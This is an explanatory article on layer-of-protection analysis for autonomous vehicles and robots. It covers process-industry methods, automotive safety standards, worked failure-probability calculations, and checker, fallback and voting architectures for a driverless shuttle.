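# Layers of protection in autonomous systems and the effect of uncertain perception

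## What layers of protection are and why autonomous systems need them

A protection layer is a measure that can by itself stop a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or reduce the harm if the accident happens anyway. Engineers usually give a hazardous machine several layers, so that if one fails, another can still protect the people nearby. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations have used this approach for decades. Developers of driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and drones now use it too, combining a cautious planner, a component that checks the planner's output, an emergency brake, a fallback manoeuvre and sometimes a human supervisor.

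Layers of protection work differently in autonomous systems. Pressure in a tank physically forces a relief valve open, but a driverless vehicle's emergency brake acts only if software concludes from camera or radar data that something is in the way. That software can be wrong. If several layers rely on the same mistaken perception of the road, they may protect people much less than the same number of independent layers would.

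### From the chemical plant

*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists the layers of a typical plant: the design of the process, the control system, automatic safety systems, passive devices such as dikes and blast walls, relief valves, and people who intervene. If the pressure in a vessel starts to climb, the control system, which keeps the plant within its normal limits, cuts back the feed. If the pressure keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator has to step in. Past a higher set point, an automatic shutdown, called a trip, closes the feed valves. If that fails, the relief valve opens and lets the excess out. The dikes and the emergency services come last, and they limit how many people get hurt once an accident has happened.

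A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act, and the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of demands on which it fails. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best. Layers also change how often other layers have to act. An alarm that brings the operator in early reduces demands on the automatic shutdown, while an unreliable control system increases them. Simple arithmetic is enough to combine the PFDs of several layers if they fail independently, but independence is hard to achieve.

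For a long time companies had no agreed way to decide how many layers were enough. CCPS recalls that the decision sometimes went to whoever argued loudest or longest. In the late 1980s the American chemical manufacturers' association put "sufficient layers of protection" into its code of practice, and in 1993 CCPS outlined a method for judging whether the layers were sufficient. Several firms developed the method separately, and at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997 they agreed that someone should write it down. The method, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), examines how effective each layer is and compares the layers' combined effect with a level of risk that the company has declared tolerable.

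Layers of protection can be out of service when they are needed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes an explosion in which a shock wave and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people. The plant had several layers of protection against excess pressure, but on the day of the accident the pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock (a device that blocks dangerous control actions) was bypassed, and the relief valves were out of service because they had leaked after earlier openings. All three failures came from a habit of disabling safeguards to keep production going. Safety engineers call the failures of two layers dependent when one makes the other more likely or when both have the same cause.

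Nuclear engineers call their version of layered protection defence in depth. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, orders it in five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it, controlling the accidents that the designers foresaw, managing severe ones, and responding outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The group recognised that this scheme is vulnerable to fires, floods and earthquakes, which can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. The best-known picture of layered defences comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (2000) compared them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active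 failures, the mistakes of people on the spot. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers introduced long before. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's ten years of development and John Wreathall's direct influence on it. The model doesn't explain why holes line up. In autonomous systems, an important reason is that layers which use the same information tend to have holes in the same place.

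### A shuttle at a crossing

A driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route through a town. As it approaches a pedestrian crossing, a pedestrian steps out. Three layers of protection can prevent a collision.

The planner belongs to the nominal channel, the main software that perceives, plans and drives in normal operation. Ideally, it detects the pedestrian while she is still on the kerb and slows the shuttle early, so that no hard braking is needed when she steps into the road. The checker is a separate component that calculates the shuttle's stopping distance, compares it with the distance to the nearest person or obstacle, and rejects any plan that leaves too little room. The emergency brake operates independently of any plan. It brakes as hard as the tyres allow when an object lies in the shuttle's path and a collision is imminent.

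The planner must respond to every pedestrian who steps out. The checker needs to intervene only when the planner proposes something unsafe, and the brake only when the checker also fails to catch the unsafe plan. A brake behind two good layers may therefore go months without acting, which makes it hard to learn from everyday operation how reliable it is.

All three layers need to detect and locate a person. The designer may give the brake its own radar or feed it the same list of detected objects that the planner uses. A block diagram shows three layers either way, but the two designs do not give the same protection.

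### Broken parts and misread scenes

A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a shuttle that keeps moving towards a person in its path. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it depends on how often this happens and how hard the shuttle hits. Road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, judged by what society will accept in the given context (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

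The car industry has one standard for parts that break and another for parts that work but misread the scene. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hardware and software faults that depart from the design, such as a braking controller that burns out or a programming error that makes the software discard its own brake command. It defines hazards as only those sources of harm that come from malfunctioning behaviour. The standard is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

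The shuttle can also miss the pedestrian when nothing has broken. If the sun is low behind the pedestrian, the camera and processor can work normally and the code can follow its specification, yet the pedestrian may not appear in the list of objects. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers such cases. The underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or design that causes danger without a breakdown. The specification may be insufficient because nobody thought to require the shuttle to cope with low sun, or a sensor or algorithm may be unable to do what the specification requires. The circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the low sun, is a triggering condition.

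Triggering conditions are usually combinations of factors. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that when a detector misses an object, the condition includes the object and whatever else kept the detector from finding it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. Low sun may completely hide a pedestrian in a pale coat but not one in a dark coat, so a test drive in low sun proves little. Other sensors have their own weaknesses. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) mentions radar "ghosts", which are echoes that look like objects where there are none.

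Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the rear half of an articulated bus it was following. Its sensors had detected both halves, but its tracking software kept the front half and ignored the rear. Someone could call this a software defect rather than a functional insufficiency. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures.

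A common remedy for a broken part is a spare. If one of a shuttle's cameras breaks, another of the same make takes over. But the spare doesn't help against low sun, because the light that blinds one camera also blinds the one next to it. Protection has to come from something that fails under different conditions, such as a radar or a rule that slows the shuttle whenever the light is poor.

These terms are less clearly defined than this account suggests. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), ISO 21448 uses functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions to explain hazardous behaviour, but defines both in terms of hazardous behaviour. This circularity matters little in a worked example, but it makes insufficiencies and triggering conditions harder to count. Both standards are also being revised. A draft of the software part of the third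 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* is available, and work on a new ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

### When nobody is watching the road

In an ordinary car, the driver makes up for most of these weaknesses, for example by braking for a pedestrian that the assistance system missed. ISO 26262 accounts for the driver by grading each hazard partly on how controllable the situation is. Koopman and Widen point out that this grading becomes doubtful once the vehicle has no driver.

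Driverless operation is not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the railway's tracks and signals separate its trains, so its control system has little to interpret. A driverless shuttle in a town lacks these protections. The paper describes the shuttle's task as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The first two steps produce a world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings, which the other two rely on. The shuttle can therefore hit a pedestrian either because the world model lacks her or because the planner made a bad decision although the model was correct. A checker that reads the same world model can catch the bad decision but not the missing pedestrian.

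A human driver also decides when not to drive, just as a pilot decides, without help from the aircraft, not to fly in extreme weather. Designers state the roads, speeds, weather and traffic a system is built for, and these conditions are called its operational design domain (ODD). Koopman and Widen argue that, with no human in charge, the system must by default enforce its own ODD. It has to refuse a trip in fog if its designers excluded fog, and it has to respond acceptably to a downpour that wasn't forecast. Stopping safely is complicated, and they consider it even harder to recognise when to stop. A model trained on pictures with few people in yellow clothes may fail to identify a construction worker in yellow, and its output may give no sign of the error.

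So the protection layers themselves have to interpret the surroundings. This departs from practice in the process industry, where HSE advises engineers to prefer simple technical solutions to complex ones. No device as simple as a pressure switch can distinguish a person about to cross the road from a person waiting for a bus. In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern conclude that in complex environments the layers must rely on software that the proposed European regulation would class as AI. They add that even simple safety concepts can then become very extensive.

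Koopman and Widen describe an accident in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting the pedestrian, and then stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the victim underneath. Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a system is designed to enter when it cannot continue. In this case, it caused harm because the software's model of the scene was wrong.

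Researchers disagree about how much of established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems. Koopman and Widen want to rewrite its basic definitions so that safety covers legal and ethical limits and harm to bystanders' interests, such as when a stranded robotaxi blocks a fire engine. McDermid and colleagues argue that the old principles still apply but need additions. On layers, McDermid and colleagues seem to be right. One principle they keep is to search for single points of failure, and a world model that every layer shares is an obvious candidate.

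### The LOPAAS project

Fraunhofer IESE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) and the University of York worked on this problem together in a project called LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). The project began in October 2021 with 3 million euros for three years from an internal Fraunhofer programme, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering*. The partners wanted to develop a reference safety architecture for autonomous systems, especially automated driving, and an argument for why it is safe.

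They started from a trade-off between safety and speed, which the shuttle illustrates. Its designers could assume that anyone near the kerb may step out at any moment, that the road is always wet and that the brakes are always at their weakest. These worst-case assumptions are fixed, pessimistic values used in place of measurements of the current situation. A shuttle built on them would be safe, but it would have to pass every bus stop very slowly. Adler, who led the project, told Fraunhofer in August 2023 that current approaches lose speed in this way and also struggle with simultaneous risks, such as a pedestrian appearing on the left and a cyclist on the right.

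The trade-off follows from the physics of braking, but the evidence that it already makes rides worse for passengers is weaker. Fraunhofer IESE says pilot studies by car manufacturers confirm passengers' impression of mostly "slow and hesitant" vehicles, but it names neither the manufacturers nor the studies.

Fraunhofer IESE contributed dynamic risk management, in which the vehicle estimates the risk of its options during operation instead of assuming the worst. It also contributed the Uncertainty Wrapper, a tool that lets a system account for uncertainty in its perception. Fraunhofer IKS worked on making AI-based situation recognition trustworthy and on monitoring its uncertainty while the vehicle drives. York contributed its experience with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

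The project closed on 11 June 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's closing announcement, *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024), claims that the project realized the reference architecture and that its results went directly into international documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI. It also claims that the project's work on uncertainty contributed to the German specification DIN SPEC 92005. The announcement gives no figures for how much faster a vehicle could drive or how many collisions it would avoid. Adler's claims ten months earlier were more specific and more modest. He said that the approach worked very well in simple environments like warehouses, where the company Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts, and that the team would spend the rest of the project adapting it to complex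 traffic.

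## How the combined effect of several layers is calculated

LOPA combines layers by multiplication. An analyst estimates how often something happens that could lead to a particular accident and multiplies that frequency by the PFD of every layer that could still prevent it. The formula is:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

If two layers each fail on one demand in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a hundred. According to Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, failure probabilities can be multiplied this way only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event, which is the mishap that starts the sequence. Autonomous systems have trouble meeting either condition.

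### A fuel tank, step by step

In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, a British fuel storage terminal, overflowed. The vapour ignited, and the explosion destroyed much of the site and damaged the buildings around it. LOPA then became the recommended method for deciding how much overfill protection such sites need. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an accident of this kind. Chambers's figures are typical of the studies he reviewed over 20 years, though he warns against reusing them elsewhere.

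The analyst first chooses one scenario with one outcome. In this case, a tank overflows while a ship is delivering petrol, and the vapour cloud explodes.

The analyst next estimates how often each initiating event occurs. The level gauge sticks about 0.1 times a year, but this matters only while someone is filling the tank. Fifty deliveries of 24 hours each take up 13.7% of the year, so there are 0.0137 dangerous failures a year. For human mistakes, the analyst multiplies the chance of an error by the number of opportunities. If operators open the valves to the wrong tank in one delivery out of 200, 50 deliveries a year give 0.25 mistakes a year.

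The analyst also allows for circumstances that are not layers. A large vapour cloud forms only in calm weather, which occurs 3% of the time at the example site, and Chambers gives a probability of 0.8 that the cloud ignites late enough to cause a large explosion.

The analyst then lists the layers. A high-level alarm alerts the control room, a second operator checks the level separately, and an automatic trip stops the flow. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 if it counts as a protection layer. The last column of the table includes the factors for weather and ignition.

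| Initiating event | Times a year during filling | PFD of alarm | PFD of second operator | PFD of trip | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Operator selects wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Operator miscalculates free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Ship pumps too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
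| Inlet valve sticks open | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The total is about 22 explosions per million years. Because such an explosion could kill people outside the site, Chambers sets the tolerable frequency at 0.1 per million years, so the total is about 220 times the tolerable level. The site can reach that level by adding a layer with a PFD of about 0.0046 or lower, or by improving its existing layers. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the change included.

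Chambers wrote the paper because many analysts consider only one initiating event, or only the worst one. In this example they would find a gap of 60 instead of 220 and install a protection system that is too weak.

### Which measures count as layers

The alarm has a PFD of 1 in two rows of the table, so it gets no credit there. It uses the same gauge as the control room, so when the gauge sticks, the alarm stays silent. When the inlet valve sticks open, the alarm may sound, but the operator cannot stop the flow with that valve. The consultancy Primatech warns that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another, and that analysts often get this wrong. To qualify, a measure must at least be independent, effective and auditable.

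To be effective, a layer has to do the whole job in time. After Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of specialists from industry and the regulator, wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Under its guidance, an alarm is only part of a layer, which also includes the display, the operator who responds, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. A gas detector that only reports an overflow is also incomplete.

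A layer is auditable if someone can verify from tests and records that it works as claimed. An operator can count as a layer if they check the tanks at fixed times under a written procedure, but not if they only look in occasionally. GE's *LOPA workflow*, a software manual, cites a slightly longer list from the process industry standard IEC 61511: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability.

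Independence is easy to overlook even in a careful analysis. In Chambers' example, the second operator stops an overfill by setting off the automatic trip. If the trip's shut-off valve sticks, the operator's check and the trip both fail, yet the table multiplies their PFDs as though they were independent. Under the group's own guidance on detecting overflows, one layer must not rely on a valve or pump that belongs to another.

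For a first estimate, analysts take PFDs from published tables. The CCPS handbook, in a table that AIChE later corrected, uses 0.01 for a relief valve, 0.01 for a rupture disc (a metal sheet that bursts at a set pressure) and 0.1 for an ordinary control system. These values are rough. For relief valves, the same table lists published figures from 0.1 down to 0.00001, depending on how well a plant inspects and maintains the valves. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, uses 0.01 for the failure of a control loop, a tenth of the handbook's figure for a control system, and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, the same figure as HSE.

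### The shuttle as an event tree and a fault tree

No comparable table exists for the planner of a driverless shuttle, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that ten times a year a pedestrian steps out so close to the shuttle that it will hit her unless it reacts. The planner has a PFD of 0.01, the checker 0.01 and the emergency brake 0.1. If all three are independent:

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 collisions a year

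That is one collision every 10,000 years for a single shuttle, or one every ten years for a fleet of 1,000. If the operator tolerated only 0.00001 collisions per shuttle per year, the rate would be ten times too high. In the calculation, a fourth layer with a PFD of 0.1 would reduce it to the tolerated level.

An event tree shows the same calculation in a series of forks, starting with the ten pedestrians a year. At the first fork, the planner slows the shuttle in time for 9.9 of them and fails for 0.1. The checker then rejects the unsafe plan in 0.099 cases a year and misses it in 0.001. Finally, the brake stops the shuttle in 0.0009 cases, and 0.0001 end in a collision. The four outcomes add up to the original ten.

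The tree also shows what the PFDs mean. The checker's 0.01 is the share of the planner's dangerous failures that it misses, so its success rate on harmless plans is little evidence of this figure. The checker has to step in about once in ten years, and the brake about once in a thousand years.

An event tree can include more than two outcomes, whereas a LOPA sheet deals with one at a time. For example, a brake that acts late may still reduce the impact speed from 30 to 10 kilometres per hour, and this outcome can have its own branch. Jahanian calls a measure preventive if it makes the accident less likely, and a mitigation if it only makes the consequences less severe. To assess mitigation, he divides the possible consequences into grades of severity and estimates how often each grade occurs. The company can then set a tolerable frequency for each grade, or multiply each frequency by its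 severity and add up the results.

A fault tree starts with the accident at the top, here "shuttle hits pedestrian", and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate below the accident joins the events that must all occur: the pedestrian steps out, and the planner, the checker and the brake all fail. An OR gate below each layer joins the possible reasons for its failure. The planner may choose a bad manoeuvre, the checker may miscalculate the stopping distance, and the brake's hydraulics may leak. Each layer may also fail because the pedestrian is missing from its list of detected objects.

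If all three layers read the same list, the pedestrian missing from it is a single event that appears in three places in the fault tree. A correct analysis counts this event once and shows that it is enough to defeat all three layers. This connection is easy to miss in an event tree. An analyst can enter a higher PFD for the checker in cases where the planner has already failed, but has to know that figure. Jahanian therefore recommends fault trees wherever dependencies are too large to ignore, although they require special software and expertise.

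He also demonstrates another way to handle shared parts, using the example of fires in a road tunnel. Putting out the fire, extracting the smoke and getting people out are separate functions, but they use some of the same equipment. His model divides the tunnel's equipment into ten subsystems that fail independently, each either available or not, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. The model calculates each state's probability, which functions still work and how bad the fire would be.

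A shuttle's designer could list cameras, radars and processors in the same way. But in the model each subsystem is either available or unavailable, and a camera blinded by low sun would still count as available.

### Where the method fits autonomous systems badly

A relief valve acts only when the pressure rises, so engineers can count the demands on it. A planner's perception runs continuously, with no clear boundary between one demand and the next. If the shuttle's camera delivers ten images a second, the software interprets 360,000 images in a ten-hour day. Missing the pedestrian in one image is harmless if the software finds her in the next, but missing her in twenty images in a row may be fatal. The figure of "ten demands a year" in the shuttle calculation therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a demand.

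For equipment that works continuously, engineers usually state the failure rate per hour. HSE, for example, accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours for a control system that is not specially built for safety, which is about 0.09 failures in a year of continuous operation. Such a rate can enter the formula only as the frequency of an initiating event. It cannot replace a PFD, because multiplying one frequency by another does not give an accident frequency.

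The nominal channel is often the cause of the danger, and in that case it cannot count as a layer, just as the tank's alarm cannot count when its own gauge has failed. In the shuttle calculation, the danger comes from outside and the planner protects against it. But the planner can also create the danger, for example by moving off while someone is still on the crossing. The nominal channel also caused the danger when the robotaxi drove into the articulated bus.

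Suppose the planner makes one such mistake a year, which is also an invented figure. Only the checker and the brake remain, so the calculation is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 collisions a year. That is ten times the frequency of collisions with pedestrians who step out, even though the planner makes this mistake only a tenth as often as pedestrians step out. If the planner moved off because the person was missing from the object list, and the checker reads that list too, the checker can't be counted either. The result is then 0.1 collisions a year, or one every ten years for a single shuttle.

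A layer's PFD also depends on the situation. Suppose the planner fails on one demand in a thousand in good light but on 91 in a thousand at dusk or in rain, and one demand in ten occurs in those poorer conditions. Its average PFD is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, the figure used in the shuttle calculation. The planner's actual PFD is a tenth of this average in good light and about nine times the average at dusk or in rain.

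At the fuel tank, the weather affects whether a vapour cloud forms but not whether the alarm works, so analysts can treat it as a separate factor. The Buncefield guidance allows this only if the factor is independent of the layers. The weather is not independent of the shuttle's layers, because rain obscures the camera's view and lengthens the stopping distance.

An analyst could prepare one sheet for good light and another for dusk and rain, and add up the results, as Chambers does with initiating events. This would account for layers that get worse in the same conditions, which multiplying average PFDs does not. But the analyst would need a PFD for every layer in each set of conditions, and would have to decide how finely to divide the conditions.

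### When one attacker can reach two layers

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) rewrites the formula for chemical plants that hackers might attack, so that it no longer requires independence. IEC 61511 strongly recommends giving a plant's control system and safety system separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies, which makes their ordinary breakdowns close to independent. But in many plants the two systems still exchange data over a network. An attacker who has taken over the control system may find it easier to reach the safety system through that connection, because the safety system is set up to trust the control system.

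Tantawy and colleagues therefore replace the product of the two failure probabilities with the probability that both systems fail together. For attacks alone, it is:

P(both) = C × (S + L) + S × R − C × S × (L + R)

C is the chance that an attacker breaks directly into the control system, and S is the chance of breaking directly into the safety system. L is the chance of getting from the control system into the safety system, and R is the chance of the reverse. If the systems are not connected, L and R are zero, and the formula reduces to C × S, the ordinary product for independent layers.

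The paper applies the method to a reactor tank that may overflow, using a simulated process with real control equipment at Qatar University. It estimates C at 0.033 and R at 0.28, and chooses 0.003 for S and 0.0426 for L as design targets. With these values, the probability that an attacker disables both systems is about 0.0023. Multiplying the two systems' overall chances of being compromised gives about 0.00015, which is too low by a factor of more than 15.

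Under ordinary LOPA, the reactor's safety function could fail on at most one demand in 113. Most of that requirement, 100 of the 113, comes from cases where the control system starts the overflow and so cannot count as a layer. Including attacks in the calculation tightens the limit to one in 117 even if nobody can break into the safety system, and to about one in 500 at the chosen design targets.

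The paper then considers a trial design with a better-protected connection (L = 0.03) but a safety system slightly easier to attack directly (S = 0.004). The limit on hardware failures tightens to one in 643 demands, so the trial design's hardware, which fails once in 600, is no longer good enough. If S rises above about 0.0067, the design cannot meet the target even with hardware that never breaks down.

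These results depend on attack probabilities that nobody knows well. The researchers took their values from their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that no agreed data exist. An error of 0.001 in S changes the required risk reduction by about 15% when the attack probabilities are low and about 80% near the limit.

Low sun or fog can disable several of a shuttle's layers at once, as the attacker does in the reactor. The formula could also be rewritten for this case, but the analyst would need to know how often all the layers miss the same person. An engineer can trace an attacker's possible routes on a network diagram, but nobody has a complete list of the scenes that a camera and its software will misread.

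### Few calculations for autonomous systems so far

Published LOPA calculations for autonomous vehicles, ships or robots seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Wen's study of people who take over when a plant's automatic control fails is fairly close. It combines LOPA with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of one event can depend on another. But Wen classes even conventional control systems as AI, so the study concerns much simpler technology than a driverless shuttle.

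Recent work on ships uses layers of protection or the related trees. In *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Twomey (2025) sets out five levels of protection for crewless ships, similar to those in the nuclear industry. Twomey tries the wider method on navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in the onshore control centre and a loss of situational awareness. In *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Voutzoulidis and Tigkas combine fault trees with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions even where no part has failed.

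A lack of data may be one reason the numbers are missing. Chambers could draw on 20 years of studies from plants that do much the same thing every day. Twomey finds minimal historical data and very few practical examples for crewless ships, so an analyst has little basis for estimating either the initiating frequency or the PFDs.

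## The protection layers of an autonomous system

To estimate the PFD of one of the shuttle's layers, an analyst must know what inputs the layer uses, how fast it must act and what can make it fail. Suppose the shuttle approaches the crossing at 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second. If it brakes hard on a dry road, at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs 4.6 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond.

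### From the sensors to the brakes

The operational design domain (ODD) limits act before anyone steps into the shuttle's path. Software compares the weather, the light, the shuttle's position and the state of its sensors with the conditions the designers allowed, then permits the trip, lowers the speed or ends automated driving. It usually has seconds or minutes to do so, because conditions such as fog seldom develop instantly. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) proposes separate ODD sensors that trigger a change of driving mode when conditions no longer suit components such as neural networks. This layer cannot respond to a condition that the designers did not think to measure. For example, a visibility sensor may report clear air while low sun blinds the camera.

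The nominal channel uses the most inputs: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a map and the shuttle's own speed. It locates the pedestrian, predicts whether she will step out, and plans a path and speed several times a second. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, timed Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo in simulation. Detecting the objects in a scene took 69 milliseconds on average and 129 at worst. The shuttle travels about a metre in 129 milliseconds. The nominal channel fails if it misses an object or wrongly predicts what a detected object will do.

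The checker takes the planned path and a description of the surroundings, and accepts or rejects the path. It has to finish within one planning cycle, because after that the plan is out of date. If it uses the planner's object list, it will miss any object missing from that list. A checker with its own perception can detect a pedestrian the planner missed, but it gives the shuttle a second perception system that can make mistakes.

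The emergency brake uses only the distance and closing speed of whatever is in the shuttle's path, and it either brakes fully or does nothing. It has less time to act than any other layer. If a pedestrian steps out three metres ahead, the shuttle will hit her at about 18 kilometres per hour even if the brake responds instantly. Late detection, wet roads and a trigger threshold set high to avoid false alarms all increase the impact speed.

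The fallback takes over when the nominal channel fails or the checker rejects its plan, and it brings the shuttle to a minimal risk condition. It uses the shuttle's position and speed, and in better designs a simplified view of the surroundings, to choose between stopping in the lane, pulling over and driving on to a safer place. The manoeuvre may last many seconds, but the switch to the fallback has to be immediate, so the fallback runs all the time and keeps a plan ready. Some designs also store a last-resort manoeuvre, such as a steady stop, for when no channel delivers a usable plan. Since nothing updates the stored commands, the shuttle can hit a car that has just pulled into the lane.

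A human is the slowest layer. A driver on board can see the road even when a camera is faulty, but she needs time to look up and understand the scene. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour and lets the driver look away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed it and shows how much easier the task is when a driver is watching. In a lane-keeping assistant, a simple steering limiter prevents violent swerves without relying on perception, and the driver corrects gentle drift. One lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and engineers can test for that on the road. If nobody is watching, the software has to correct the gentle drift too.

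A remote operator sees the video from the shuttle's cameras after a delay. The operator can decide whether a stranded shuttle may drive around a parked van, but cannot react in time to a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. This layer also fails when the connection is lost or the sun shines into the camera.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

Simplex, an architecture from classical control engineering, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. At design time, engineers work out an envelope, the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. A small decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the envelope. Aircraft designers use Simplex for stability control.

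A shuttle's envelope would have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans as well as the shuttle's own motion, and nobody can list in advance all the situations that could arise. Bansal and colleagues point out that nobody has yet built a backup safety controller that can handle everything driving requires without copying most of the existing driving software.

The doer/checker pattern requires less of the simple component, the checker, which only tests the output of the doer that drives the vehicle. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) describes the version used in aircraft. Aviation has five levels of assurance, from A, the strictest, to E. A typical design puts the checker at level A so that the complex function needs only level C. This works if losing the function is less serious than a wrong output. A shuttle in moving traffic still needs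 steering after the checker rejects a plan, so designers add a fallback.

Which faults a checker covers depends on how it is built. In *SafeDSE*'s (2026) comparison of patterns, a checker on the same processor as the doer catches implausible outputs. A checker on its own processor also keeps working when the doer's hardware fails. If engineers implement the checker differently from the doer, it will not reproduce the doer's systematic faults, such as programming errors. None of these three versions detects a blinded camera that feeds both the doer and the checker.

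The combination of doer, checker and fallback has strong support in the car industry. The Autonomous, a network that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, collected published designs in *Safe Automated Driving: Requirements and Architectures* (2023). Its working group sorted them into single-channel, symmetric and asymmetric designs and rated them on six attributes, including simplicity, availability and the handling of functional insufficiencies. The most suitable designs all used doer, checker and fallback, according to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), which previews a talk on the report. The ratings were qualitative, and the group said that making the subsystems sufficiently independent was a key challenge.

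*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to connect the parts. In the channel-wise version, one monitoring system checks the plans of both the normal driving system and the fallback against its own model of the surroundings. If any of the three fails, the vehicle ends its trip. In the layer-wise version, the normal system and the fallback each have their own checker, and the vehicle may continue after the fallback fails. Both versions end in a pair of identical, simple selectors, which forward the approved commands to the steering and brakes.

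### Channels that vote

A designer can also build several channels and combine their outputs by voting. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary car that blocks part of the lane, using numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism. The vehicle meets such a car once every 50 hours, and one in ten collisions causes severe injury. If this scenario may cause at most one severe injury in a billion hours, the system can fail in at most one of every two million encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million encounters without a failure.

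The proposed design has three channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel tracks objects with its own sensor, checks whether a safe distance remains, and requests emergency braking if it does not. The vehicle brakes when at least two channels request it, because acting on one request would let any sensor's false alarm stop the vehicle, and requiring all three would let a single blinded sensor prevent braking.

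A second example shows how much testing this saves. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss none, one and two of them. A clean record over 1,000 encounters does not prove a failure rate of zero, so the calculation uses rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as many. This reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. BMW's engineers call the channels in the blocked-lane example "(mostly) independent". All three use the vehicle's own speed and an estimate of the lane from the camera and a map.

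Voting on complete driving plans is harder than voting on a brake request, where the answer is yes or no. Three well-designed channels may respond to a parked van by waiting, by passing it slowly and by passing it with more room, and all three plans may be safe. Drago and colleagues therefore describe a voter that accepts plans if they are similar enough. If no two plans are similar, the vehicle carries out its stored stop. If only one channel is still producing output, the voter accepts that channel's plan, even if it is wrong.

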